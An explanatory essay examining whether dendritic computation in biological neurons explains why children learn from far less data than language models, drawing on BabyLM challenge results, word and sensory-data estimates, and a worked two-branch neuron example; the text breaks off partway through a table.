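# Does the complexity of biological neurons explain why people learn from less data than AI?

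## What is the argument from neuron complexity to learning efficiency?

According to the neuron-complexity argument, general AI will need more computing power or more time than estimates based on simply counting neurons would imply, because neurons are complicated. General AI means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The argument was originally about what a machine could do at all, but a newer form is about how much experience a machine needs to learn. People learn to speak, drive or practise a trade from a small fraction of the data companies use to train AI systems, and the complexity of neurons is one proposed reason.

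### Simple units and biological neurons

Neurons are nerve cells that pass signals to one another at connections called synapses, as Plus Maths' *Maths in a minute* explains. Artificial networks descend from a deliberately crude model of these cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the first artificial neural network to their work. According to Quanta's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020), neuroscientists of the 1940s and 1950s came to see the neuron similarly, as a point that merely adds up its inputs.

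Most AI systems still consist of such points. A point neuron takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through one nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with inputs 1, 2 and 1 and weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.6 has a total of 0.3, so its output is 0.3. If the middle input rises to 4, the total falls to −0.5 and the output is zero. Each weight is a parameter, an adjustable number in the network, and training nudges the parameters until the outputs are right.

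In its basic operation, a biological neuron is similar to the formula for an artificial one. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse runs down its axon, a long output fibre, and releases chemicals at the synapses. Most synapses are on the receiving cell's dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs. Charged particles flow into the receiving cell, and the voltage spreads towards the cell body. If the voltage there rises high enough, that cell fires too. In a blog post on the brain and deep learning, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) compared the strength of a synapse to a weight in an artificial network.

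Unlike a point neuron, a biological neuron processes signals in its branches, called dendrites. When the voltage inside a dendrite crosses a threshold, channels in its membrane open and produce a dendritic spike, a local pulse that amplifies signals in neighbouring branches and may make the whole cell fire. An input's effect therefore depends on which other inputs have just arrived nearby. Neuroscientists use the term "dendritic computation" for this nonlinear processing, which happens within single branches before signals reach the cell body. The formula for a point neuron leaves this out because every input goes into the same sum, regardless of where it arrives.

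### Ability and learning

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), gives the example of a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours. Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving models, even counting the teenager's some 16 years of physical experience. Frank (2023), who compared children with language models, notes that by middle childhood, children quickly master new games and devices.

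Continual learning means learning new things one after another while keeping the old ones. A nurse who moves to a new ward picks up its routines in a few weeks and still knows how to take blood. Artificial networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when training moves on to a later one. Partly for that reason, developers usually train a language model, freeze its parameters and release it. The released model can still pick up a task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change its parameters. Without some external memory, the model loses what it learned once the input is gone.

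Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs are noisy, distorted or unlike those seen in training. For example, someone who learned to drive in dry daylight can drive a borrowed car on a wet road at night without learning to drive again, though they may drive less well.

Data efficiency is different from parameter efficiency, which is how few adjustable numbers a network needs to reach a given level of performance. A network with more complex units might do the same job with a tenth of the parameters but still need just as many training examples, so evidence that complex units improve parameter efficiency is not evidence that they improve data efficiency.

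All of this is separate from trained ability, which is what a system can do after training, however much training it took. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrated the difference in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel expected the student with 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said today's models are like the student with 10,000 hours, only more so.

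Complicated neurons could reduce the number of examples a learner needs, even if they do not expand what it can learn to do. Enough simple units can imitate a complicated one. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* describes a study at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in which an artificial network of five to eight layers reproduced the behaviour of one simulated neuron. So a shortage of dendrites is unlikely to put any particular skill out of reach. But a network that can represent a solution will not necessarily find it quickly, because training has to use examples to select one setting of the parameters from an enormous number. If the structure of dendrites happens to favour the kinds of pattern found in the world, a learner built from them has fewer settings to rule out and needs fewer examples. If it favours the wrong patterns, it does not help and may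 do harm. The argument is coherent, but nothing so far shows that it is true.

### The older argument

The older form of the argument was about how much computation the brain does. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected computers to match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow by about 2030. Dettmers objected that Kurzweil's estimate counted only neurons, synapses and firing rates, and argued that a single neuron resembles a small image-recognition network once dendritic spikes are included. Dettmers argued that including them raises the brain compute estimate (the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does) so much that brain-like supercomputers probably won't be possible until after 2080.

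Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, reached a similar conclusion by considering software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarises his argument that to build human-level AI, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought scientists were unlikely to reach that understanding by 2045.

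Dettmers anticipated the reply that better algorithms might need less computation than the brain uses, and called it unfalsifiable because only success could prove it. Language models built from point neurons, which have no dendrites, have since learned to write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems. In November 2025, Patel remarked in passing that models were obviously better than the average human at language, mathematics and coding. This leaves open whether Dettmers counted the brain's operations correctly, but it undermines using such a count to estimate how much computation a machine needs for a given ability.

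People still make the claim about ability. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch scientists found that human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals, and suggested that this may help explain language, imagination and problem-solving. That may well be right about how people differ from other mammals, but it is harder to apply to what machines lack, because some machines already handle language without such neurons.

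### The move from ability to learning

After the remark about language, mathematics and coding, Patel asked whether models were also better than the average human at learning. Sutskever had no doubt that people were still ahead. Patel later asked how developers would have to rethink training to get something like human learning. Sutskever said that there is probably a way, and that the existence of people proves it can be done. But he added that there might be "another blocker", which is that human neurons "do more compute than we think". If that is true and plays an important role, he said, achieving human-like learning might be more difficult.

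Sutskever attached two conditions to this possibility, then said that, regardless, human learning points to some machine-learning principle, which he declined to describe. He later estimated that a system that learns as well as a person might exist in 5 to 20 years. He was naming a way his own optimism could turn out to be wrong, so it would be a stretch to cite him as a believer in the neuron-complexity argument.

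The remark could also mean two different things, which would need different evidence. One is that neurons do more arithmetic than people have assumed, so the brain is a bigger network than its synapse count suggests, and its size explains why people learn from less data. The other is that dendrites do a particular kind of processing that makes learning quick, regardless of the network's size.

A bolder version of the argument appeared in October 2026 in 科学网's *人脑为何比AI更灵活？* ("Why is the human brain more flexible than AI?"), an article from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. A team under the neuroscientist Xu Ninglong trained mice to respond to sounds according to a hidden rule, then changed the rule without warning once the mice had learned it. The team used a microscope that shows activity in living cells to record the dendrites and cell bodies of the same neurons in the auditory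 cortex. Activity in the uppermost dendrites reflected the rule the mouse had inferred, while activity in the cell body mainly reflected the sound. The team also interfered with the dendrites during the task. *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the cell's flexible output depended on the rule signal in the dendrites.

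From there 科学网 moves to a cell-level explanation of the difference between brains and AI, which it says needs at least ten thousand times as much training as a person for language and image recognition. The experiment is good evidence that dendrites take part in flexible behaviour, at least in mice, but it did not measure whether they reduce the amount of data a learner needs. That would take a comparison between learners with and without them. The explanation also fits awkwardly with the article's own account, in which the quick adjustment happens in the cell's ongoing activity and synapses change only later, to store conclusions that have proved reliable. The nearest equivalent in a language model is in-context learning, which is arguably where models compare best with people.

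Other work in mice links dendrites to learning more directly. NeuroCure's *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain* reports that dendrites, together with the interneurons that act on them, are central to flexible learning in the part of the cortex that controls voluntary movement. Again, the finding concerns how mouse brains learn and does not compare them with AI.

### Four steps to a later forecast

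Put together as a reason to expect general AI later, the revived argument runs like this:

1. People learn much more efficiently than AI systems do.
2. The cause is computation inside neurons.
3. General AI needs that efficiency.
4. Reproducing the cause is costly or far off.

These grounds justify a longer forecast only if all four steps hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives each step a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the whole argument can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely.

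Step 1 is the least controversial. Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. The width of that range shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as experience. The next section tests this step for language by comparing children with language models. A later section covers whether people are still more robust than AI, a related claim that people often make alongside it.

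Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Dendrites would have to compute something that a simple unit does not, and this computation would have to reduce the amount of data needed, prevent forgetting or make the learner more robust. Four of the questions below cover these points in turn. Two more cover rival causes, first the size of the brain, then inherited knowledge, innate drives or a better learning algorithm. If one of these rivals explains the gap, general AI might still be a long way off because nobody may know how to build the missing piece, but neurons would not be the reason for the delay.

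Step 3 depends partly on the meaning of general AI. Sutskever told Patel to picture something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Under that definition, the step is nearly true automatically. If general AI means a system that can already do the jobs, inefficient training might be good enough. Patel observes that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to become a competent developer would not be worth training. A company, however, can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions.

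Step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the argument can support an earlier forecast for general AI instead of a later one. Suppose dendrites are the cause of the learning gap. 科学网 concludes that engineers could build the mechanism into their algorithms and get AI that infers new rules from a handful of samples, which would bring general AI nearer. Idan Segev, one of the scientists behind the Hebrew University study, has similarly called for replacing each simple unit in today's networks with a small deep network that stands in for a neuron. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. If it does, and the replacement is inexpensive to run, a forecaster who accepts the first three steps should expect general AI sooner. A delay requires an obstacle, either hardware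 costs of the sort that Dettmers calculated or the slow progress of neuroscience that Allen expected. Steps 3 and 4 come up again in the discussion of whether the learning gap justifies later forecasts.

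## How large is the gap between children and language models?

Frontier models (the most capable at any given time) train on between 50,000 and a million times as many words as a person meets while growing up. That ratio is the usual evidence that people learn more efficiently than AI systems, but it compares learners with very different abilities. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and explain tax law, which no 12-year-old can do. A fairer test of data efficiency is to train a model on about as many words as a child gets and measure how close it comes to human performance. Researchers have run that test every year since 2023. The gap is small for common grammar and much larger for knowledge of the world.

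### Counting the words

Patel estimated in June 2026 that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by the age of 18. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The estimate assumes that the person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 15 hours a day has had about 98,500 waking hours by 18, which gives 197 million words. Text contains more tokens than words, so the estimate is slightly low. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports roughly 13 million tokens for every 10 million words, a ratio that would bring the total closer to 250 million tokens. The difference hardly matters next to the language model's total, which Patel puts at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

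The other common figure for a child is 100 million words by about age 12, which is probably too high. Recordings of the adults around children under four suggest a few million words a year, which would total only tens of millions by 12. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a higher rate, about 50 million words by age five. By comparison, developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have reported training on about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens.

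| Person | Model | Model's total divided by person's |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens by 18 | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 200 million tokens by 18 | 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |
| 130 million tokens (100 million words) by 12 | 15 trillion tokens | about 115,000 |
| 130 million tokens (100 million words) by 12 | 40 trillion tokens | about 310,000 |

Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is true only near the top of the range. If children heard three times as many words as Patel assumes, the ratio would still be at least in the tens of thousands. These counts don't show how many words a model would need to match only what a 12-year-old can do, because much of a frontier model's training data covers things the child never learns.

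### Counting the senses

A child also sees, hears and touches things, and a corpus of text has none of that. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put a number on the visual part in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. LeCun allowed each fibre 10 bytes a second and gave a four-year-old 16,000 waking hours:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

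That is a little over a million gigabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20,000 gigabytes, so by this measure the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

Ten bytes a second per fibre is almost certainly too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second, an eighth as much. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to what the first sends rather than doubling it. With those corrections, the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before turning 12, and so receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. We assume the model is trained on 40 trillion tokens. English text is so predictable that each token carries only about 4 bits of information, so the whole corpus contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The 12-year-old has therefore received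 about 15 times as many bits as the model. If the text is left uncompressed, at 16 bits a token, the ratio falls to about 4. LeCun's original inputs, extended to age 12, give a ratio of about 170.

Patel also includes the senses and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still far fewer than a frontier model. Patel doesn't show the calculation, but 100 billion tokens over 18 years of waking life is about 280 a second. Twelve million bits a second from the eye, at 4 bits a token, would be 3 million tokens a second. The estimates differ so much because one includes everything that leaves the eye, while the other is closer to what a model might need to describe the scene. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for an hour receives some 43 billion bits and learns very little from them. It is hard to see how anyone could settle the right conversion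 rate. The comparison is also uneven because it counts the child's sensory input but only the model's text, and many current models train on images and video too.

Children born blind provide a better test of whether sensory data explains the gap than any conversion of bits into tokens. Vision accounts for nearly all the data in such conversions, so if the volume of data let children learn from so few words, blind children should need vastly more words or fall far behind, but they do neither. Patel says that people without sight or hearing may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel cites no study for this, though people would probably have noticed a large general deficit.

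This is a good argument against explaining the gap by the volume of sensory input, but a weaker one against the senses mattering at all. A blind child still holds a cup, drops it and hears it break. Deafblind people are the hardest case for the sensory explanation because they lack both sight and hearing, but they still move and feel things, and they learn language through touch. Everyone grows up with some experience of acting on real things and getting a response, and a small amount of it might teach as much as a great deal of text.

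Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. This claim is weaker because Patel gives no count of signed sentences. They are as much language as spoken ones, and a child with signing parents may see them all day.

### The BabyLM challenge

A cleaner comparison is to limit the number of words a model trains on and measure what it learns from them. The BabyLM challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants train a language model from scratch on no more than 100 million words, or no more than 10 million in a smaller track. They may choose their own texts or use a corpus supplied by the organisers. In 2025, the larger track's corpus contained about 29 million words from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million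 from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English edition of Wikipedia, and 9 million from other dialogue (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

In the first two years, BabyLM entrants could train their models on the same text as many times as they liked. Since 2025 the limit has been about ten passes, so a model in the larger track may process up to a billion words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that children do not hear everything from their childhood repeated hundreds of times, and that entries using more computation tended to score better in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing resources. The organisers did not cap computation directly, partly because some estimates suggest that entries are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does.

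Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes are too many, since a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence for this. The complaint is fair, because rereading gives the model more chances to learn from the same text, even though it adds no new facts, and nobody knows how many such chances a child gets from memory.

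The tests have broadened over the years. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which cover grammar, everyday knowledge, the properties of concepts, and tracking objects as they move between boxes. Others measure how well a model's difficulty with words predicts people's reading times, and whether the model learns words in the order children do.

### Grammar

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence is correct and the other has a small error, as in "The keys to the cupboard are missing" and "The keys to the cupboard is missing". A model gets the pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Twenty paid adults also judged a sample of 335 pairs each. Individually they scored close to 90%, and their pooled answers reached 96%.

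The best model in the comparison by Bazin and colleagues is GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. A network with nothing like dendrites therefore came within about four points of a single adult after training on about as many words as a child encounters, though the 2024 rules allowed it to reread them without limit.

GPT-BERT combines two ways of training a language model. GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT-style models fill in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-2, an older model that only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT scored 11 points higher, closing most of the gap between GPT-2 and a single adult, though its units are just as simple. The training task may not explain the whole gain, since the two models also differed in design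 and training text.

Training on far more data might not raise scores on this test much. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained on trillions of words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which Huebner and colleagues trained a small model on 5 million words of speech to children. On a grammar test that used only words children know, the model matched a standard one trained on 30 billion words, 6,000 times as many. Most of the text in a giant corpus seems to do little to improve a model's grasp of common grammar.

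Recent progress has been modest. In 2025 the prize for language tasks in the 100-million-word track went to a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after varying amounts of it have been blanked out. It averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of the best version of GPT-BERT. The prize in the 10-million-word track went to a model that blanks out difficult words more often than easy ones. It averaged 58.3, slightly above GPT-BERT's 57.3. Another 2025 track let models learn from a bigger model's feedback, roughly as a child learns from a parent's replies, but according to Choshen and colleagues, none of these entries did better than the models that learned from text alone.

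Many entrants have tried to copy the order in which children meet language by putting simple texts first, sorting them by sentence length, range of vocabulary or how deeply the clauses nest. None of these hand-made orders has brought consistent gains. Choosing texts according to the model's current state works better, for instance by picking those on which its predictions are least certain, but the benefit seems to come from grouping similar material together rather than from moving from easy to hard. There are small exceptions. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team raised its average over a set of language tasks from 59.70 to 60.99 by starting with short stretches of text and gradually lengthening them.

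#### Other languages

The challenge itself used only English until 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May of that year, the best grammar scores on the official leaderboard were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, and that a French model reached 85.97% on a test of Quebec French. Each language has its own test, so the scores can't be compared across languages. The English score is below GPT-BERT's 86% from 2024, perhaps partly because of the limit on passes, and entrants still had a couple of months to improve.

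The separate Chinese competition drew 18 teams. It limited training text to 102 million words but let models go through the text any number of times. Grammar scores ranged from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 82%, so a child-sized amount of text is enough only with a good training method. The overall winner went through its texts 60 times and also trained its model to predict how characters are pronounced.

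*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey. It trained very small models on 45 languages and tested many of them on agreement, the matching of verb and subject. Models trained on the equivalent of 100 million English words mostly scored above 80%, with 82% in English and 94% in French, though only 71% in Persian. The Russian model trained on a hundredth as much text scored 59%. The English results therefore extend to other languages, at least for this part of grammar.

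#### Rare constructions

Bazin and colleagues (September 2026) think that tests like BLiMP miss the hard part of learning grammar. BLiMP covers constructions that appear in almost any large sample of English, while the long debate about how children learn grammar has centred on rarer ones. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" and say "Is the boy who is smiling tall?" A child who had learned the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out such rules from speech alone and must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider.

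GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test made of such cases. It did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and 50 million words helped no more than 10 million. Other models, trained on about 10 million words of recorded conversation with children, also did little better than chance on two complicated kinds of question. Children seem to have adult-like grammar by about five. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still take more data than people get, so these models have not refuted Chomsky. They add that the failures do not show that inborn grammar is necessary either.

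The conclusion may be too strong, because the results for rare constructions that Bazin and colleagues cite come from GPT-2 and other next-word predictors. GPT-2 was already 11 points behind GPT-BERT on common grammar, and they give no result for GPT-BERT on the rare constructions. A good score would undercut the claim. Until someone reports a result, the fairest reading is that ordinary designs do have a gap on rare grammar, but we don't know whether the best designs do.

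They also complain that nobody agrees on what a realistic childhood corpus looks like. Only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text was transcribed speech, and only about 10% was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a model that was itself trained on far more text than any child encounters. That makes the 86% a little less impressive as an example of learning from human-scale data.

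More realistic text does not reliably help, though. When researchers trained two copies of GPT-2 on 4.3 million words each, one on conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, they scored the same on BLiMP. Padovani and colleagues trained a model only on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers, and it scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for a standard model. It was better than the standard model at telling the real next turn of a conversation from a random one (64% against 58%), and further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised that score to 68%.

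Bazin and colleagues take the weak effect of child-directed speech as a sign that children and language models learn by different computations, but they also allow that speech to children and ordinary prose may carry the same information about grammar. Even if the computations differ, these experiments don't show whether the difference lies in the learning rule, in what a child brings to the task or in the neurons.

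### Word meaning

Children usually hear the word "ball" when there is a ball nearby. A model that reads only text has to learn what balls are from the words that appear around "ball". Researchers have therefore trained models on what children see, using video from cameras mounted on the children's heads.

In the best-known study, published in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a single child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, less than 1% of the child's waking life in that period. The model started with no knowledge of language and learned to match each video frame with what people were saying at that moment. When given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With clean photographs of objects from outside the recordings, it was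 right only about 35% of the time.

So simple association, without dendrites or any inborn idea of what words refer to, is enough to learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. But choosing among four pictures requires much less than using a word. The model also did worse on new photographs, whereas a toddler who knows the word "ball" can generally apply it to a ball in a shop window. In this case, the data gap may be small for linking a word to familiar scenes, but it looks larger for applying the word to new ones.

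Attempts to use pictures to improve language learning have gone less well. The BabyLM challenge had a track for models trained on text and images together, and in 2024 and 2025 no entry beat the organisers' baselines. One team found that adding images lowered its model's grammar scores. These results count against the idea that sight helps children learn language from fewer words, but they do not rule it out. Captioned photographs are very different from a child's view of a room, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied limited the entries. A new challenge, announced in NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026), may give a better answer. It will begin at that year's conference and compare how efficiently infants and models that combine language with other senses learn.

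Models also learn words in a different order from children. According to Charpentier and colleagues, one entry to the 2025 workshop compared models at successive stages of training with recordings of children's speech. The children produced "a" before "the", while the models learned "the" first, perhaps because it is so common.

### Knowledge of the world, and learning on the spot

The largest gap on the BabyLM tests is in everyday knowledge. In one test, EWoK, a model chooses between a plausible and an implausible account of an ordinary situation. A standard model scored 52%, where guessing would score 50%. The English model that Jumelet and colleagues trained on 100 million words scored 27% on school science questions and 26.5% at choosing the sensible ending to a short description. Both tests have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A 12-year-old who has heard about as much English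 would do far better.

Jumelet and colleagues also compared grammar and knowledge separately. They tested their multilingual model, trained on about a billion tokens, against Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model trained on trillions more. Qwen did better on grammatical agreement in most languages, but the model trained on child-scale data did better in eight. On reading comprehension, Qwen was well ahead in every language, while the other model stayed near chance. The additional training data evidently improved knowledge a great deal but agreement only a little.

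Results from Gülbahar and colleagues fit this picture. They trained models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Grammar scores levelled off early as the models grew. Knowledge of concepts, such as which properties a kind of animal passes on to its subtypes, went on improving over much of the range, at least with 50 million words or more. The researchers suggest that it depends more on memorised associations, for which a larger model has more room. On the smallest corpora, larger models fitted the training text better but eventually did worse on the tests. (Whether a network the size of the brain could get by on much less data is a question for the section on brain size.)

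Some of the knowledge gap surely comes from what the corpora leave out, rather than from inefficient learning. People seldom say that a dropped glass falls or that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one, but children learn these things by dropping and lifting objects. With only 100 million words of text, even a perfect learner might lack the evidence to answer questions about such facts. Training on labelled examples can also hide the gap. Most of the Chinese competition's language-understanding tasks allow extra training, on between about a thousand and more than 50,000 examples. Across all the tasks, the best entry averaged 61, compared with 58 for Qwen3-0.6B and 66 for a Chinese BERT model trained on a much larger corpus.

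Conversation is another weak point. People follow unspoken rules when they talk. For example, they know that "food" is a true but useless answer to "What did you have for lunch?" A prize-winning paper at the 2025 workshop tested whether models notice when an answer breaks such rules. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but fell well short of children, and they were worst at judging whether an answer gave the right amount of information. This gap is harder to explain by the models' lack of sight or touch, because much of the relevant evidence is in the dialogue itself.

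Language models trained at this scale show hardly any in-context learning. For some tests, the organisers of the 2025 challenge retrain each model on every task. They looked into putting the task in the model's input instead, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not develop robust in-context learning. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 20 to 40 times as much text as a 100-million-word corpus contains, or two to four times as much as a model processes in ten passes over it.

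The ability to learn new tasks quickly may matter more to the question of learning efficiency than grammar scores do. A child who has heard 100 million words can pick up the rules of a new card game from a short explanation and a couple of rounds. Large language models can do something similar within a single conversation, but only after training on far more words than a child ever hears. With the methods researchers have tried so far, a model trained on a child-sized corpus learns much of the common grammar but not the ability to learn new tasks quickly.

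## What can a neuron with dendrites compute that a simple unit cannot?

Dendrites can explain why children learn from so little data only if they do something that the point neurons in a language model don't. A single neuron with dendrites can tell apart combinations of inputs that no single point neuron of the usual kind can. But a few connected point neurons can do the same, and so far nobody has found a task that only dendrites can handle. The clearest advantage of dendrites is that they do the same work with fewer cells and less wiring.

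### How a branch produces a spike

Most research on dendrites concerns pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex. One of these cells may receive around 30,000 excitatory synapses, which push it towards firing (Moldwin and Segev, 2020, *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*).

A local spike begins when several synapses close together on one branch become active at nearly the same time. At each synapse, the sending cell releases glutamate, a chemical that binds to two kinds of receptor on the branch, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA receptors open straight away and let in a little current, which raises the voltage. NMDA receptors let almost no current through at the resting voltage, because a magnesium ion blocks their channel.

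One active synapse raises the voltage too little to dislodge the magnesium, but a cluster of active synapses can raise it enough. Current then flows through the NMDA receptors and raises the voltage further, which unplugs more of them. Beyond a threshold this feedback sustains itself, and the voltage in the branch jumps and stays high for tens of milliseconds. Neuroscientists call this an NMDA spike.

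The voltage shrinks as it travels towards the cell body, so a single NMDA spike far out on the tree usually won't make the cell fire. It still has more effect than the same inputs would if they were scattered. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one synapse adds 0.2 millivolts at the cell body and the cell needs 10 millivolts to fire. Twenty scattered synapses add about 4 millivolts. If they sit in two clusters of ten, and each cluster sets off a spike that adds 6 millivolts, the total is 12 and the cell fires. Pyramidal cells also produce larger calcium spikes, which spread through the tuft of branches at the top of the cell, as *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes.

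The number of branches that can spike separately is a rough measure of how much a cell can do at once. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues report that a simulated human cell from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at the same time, compared with 14 for a rat cell. They add that it is still uncertain whether all human neurons have NMDA spikes.

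Until recently, the evidence that branches compute on their own came from cultured neurons and slices of brain tissue, according to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*. In July 2026 Attila Losonczy's team published voltage recordings from single neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, while mice explored virtual surroundings. In a completely new environment, the outer dendrites began to respond to locations before the cell body did. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, cautioned in Mesa (2026), *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, that the dendrites may have inherited some of this activity from the surrounding network, because neurons in this region connect to one another so densely. The recordings are good evidence that a dendrite and its cell body can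 carry different signals in a living animal, but weaker evidence that the dendrite produced the difference by itself.

### The two-layer model

In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed a simple formula for a cell of this kind. *Dendrites and Efficiency* summarises their result: to predict the output of a pyramidal neuron, an artificial network needs at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the threshold at the cell body. Each branch j adds up its own inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function s:

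bⱼ = s(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ)

The cell body then adds up the m branches and applies a second nonlinear function f:

y = f(v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₘbₘ)

The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of input i on branch j, and is zero if that input has no synapse there. The weight vⱼ is how strongly branch j affects the cell body. The function s is S-shaped, so a branch responds weakly until its total input nears the threshold, and then responds strongly.

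The dendrites let the cell compute more than a point neuron only because of the bend in s. If s were a straight line, each input would reach the cell body multiplied by a fixed number, v₁w₁ᵢ + v₂w₂ᵢ + … + vₘwₘᵢ, and the cell would compute no more than a point neuron, however large and elaborate its tree of dendrites.

The formula also describes a small artificial network in which every branch is a point neuron. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* that a branch can process as much information as a point neuron and differs only in where its output goes. A branch sends its output only to its own cell body, while a point neuron can send its output separately to every unit in the next layer. The cell body merges the outputs of all its branches into one signal, which usually loses some information.

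### An example with four inputs

Suppose a cell has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each equal to 1 when active and 0 when silent. It should fire for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. Call the weights a, b, c and d, and let a point neuron fire when its total reaches a threshold θ. The weights must then satisfy four conditions:

- a + b ≥ θ
- c + d ≥ θ
- a + c < θ
- b + d < θ

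Adding the conditions for the pairs that should make the cell fire gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2θ. Adding the conditions for the other two pairs gives a + b + c + d < 2θ. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and threshold works. Each input belongs to one pair that should make the cell fire and one that shouldn't, so no input by itself shows whether the cell should fire. That depends on which inputs are active together, which a single sum doesn't capture.

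A cell with two branches can solve the problem. A and B connect to one branch and C and D to the other, every synapse has a weight of 1, and a branch spikes when its total input reaches 2. The cell fires if either branch spikes.

| Active inputs | Total on the A–B branch | Total on the C–D branch | Does the cell fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| C and D | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | No |
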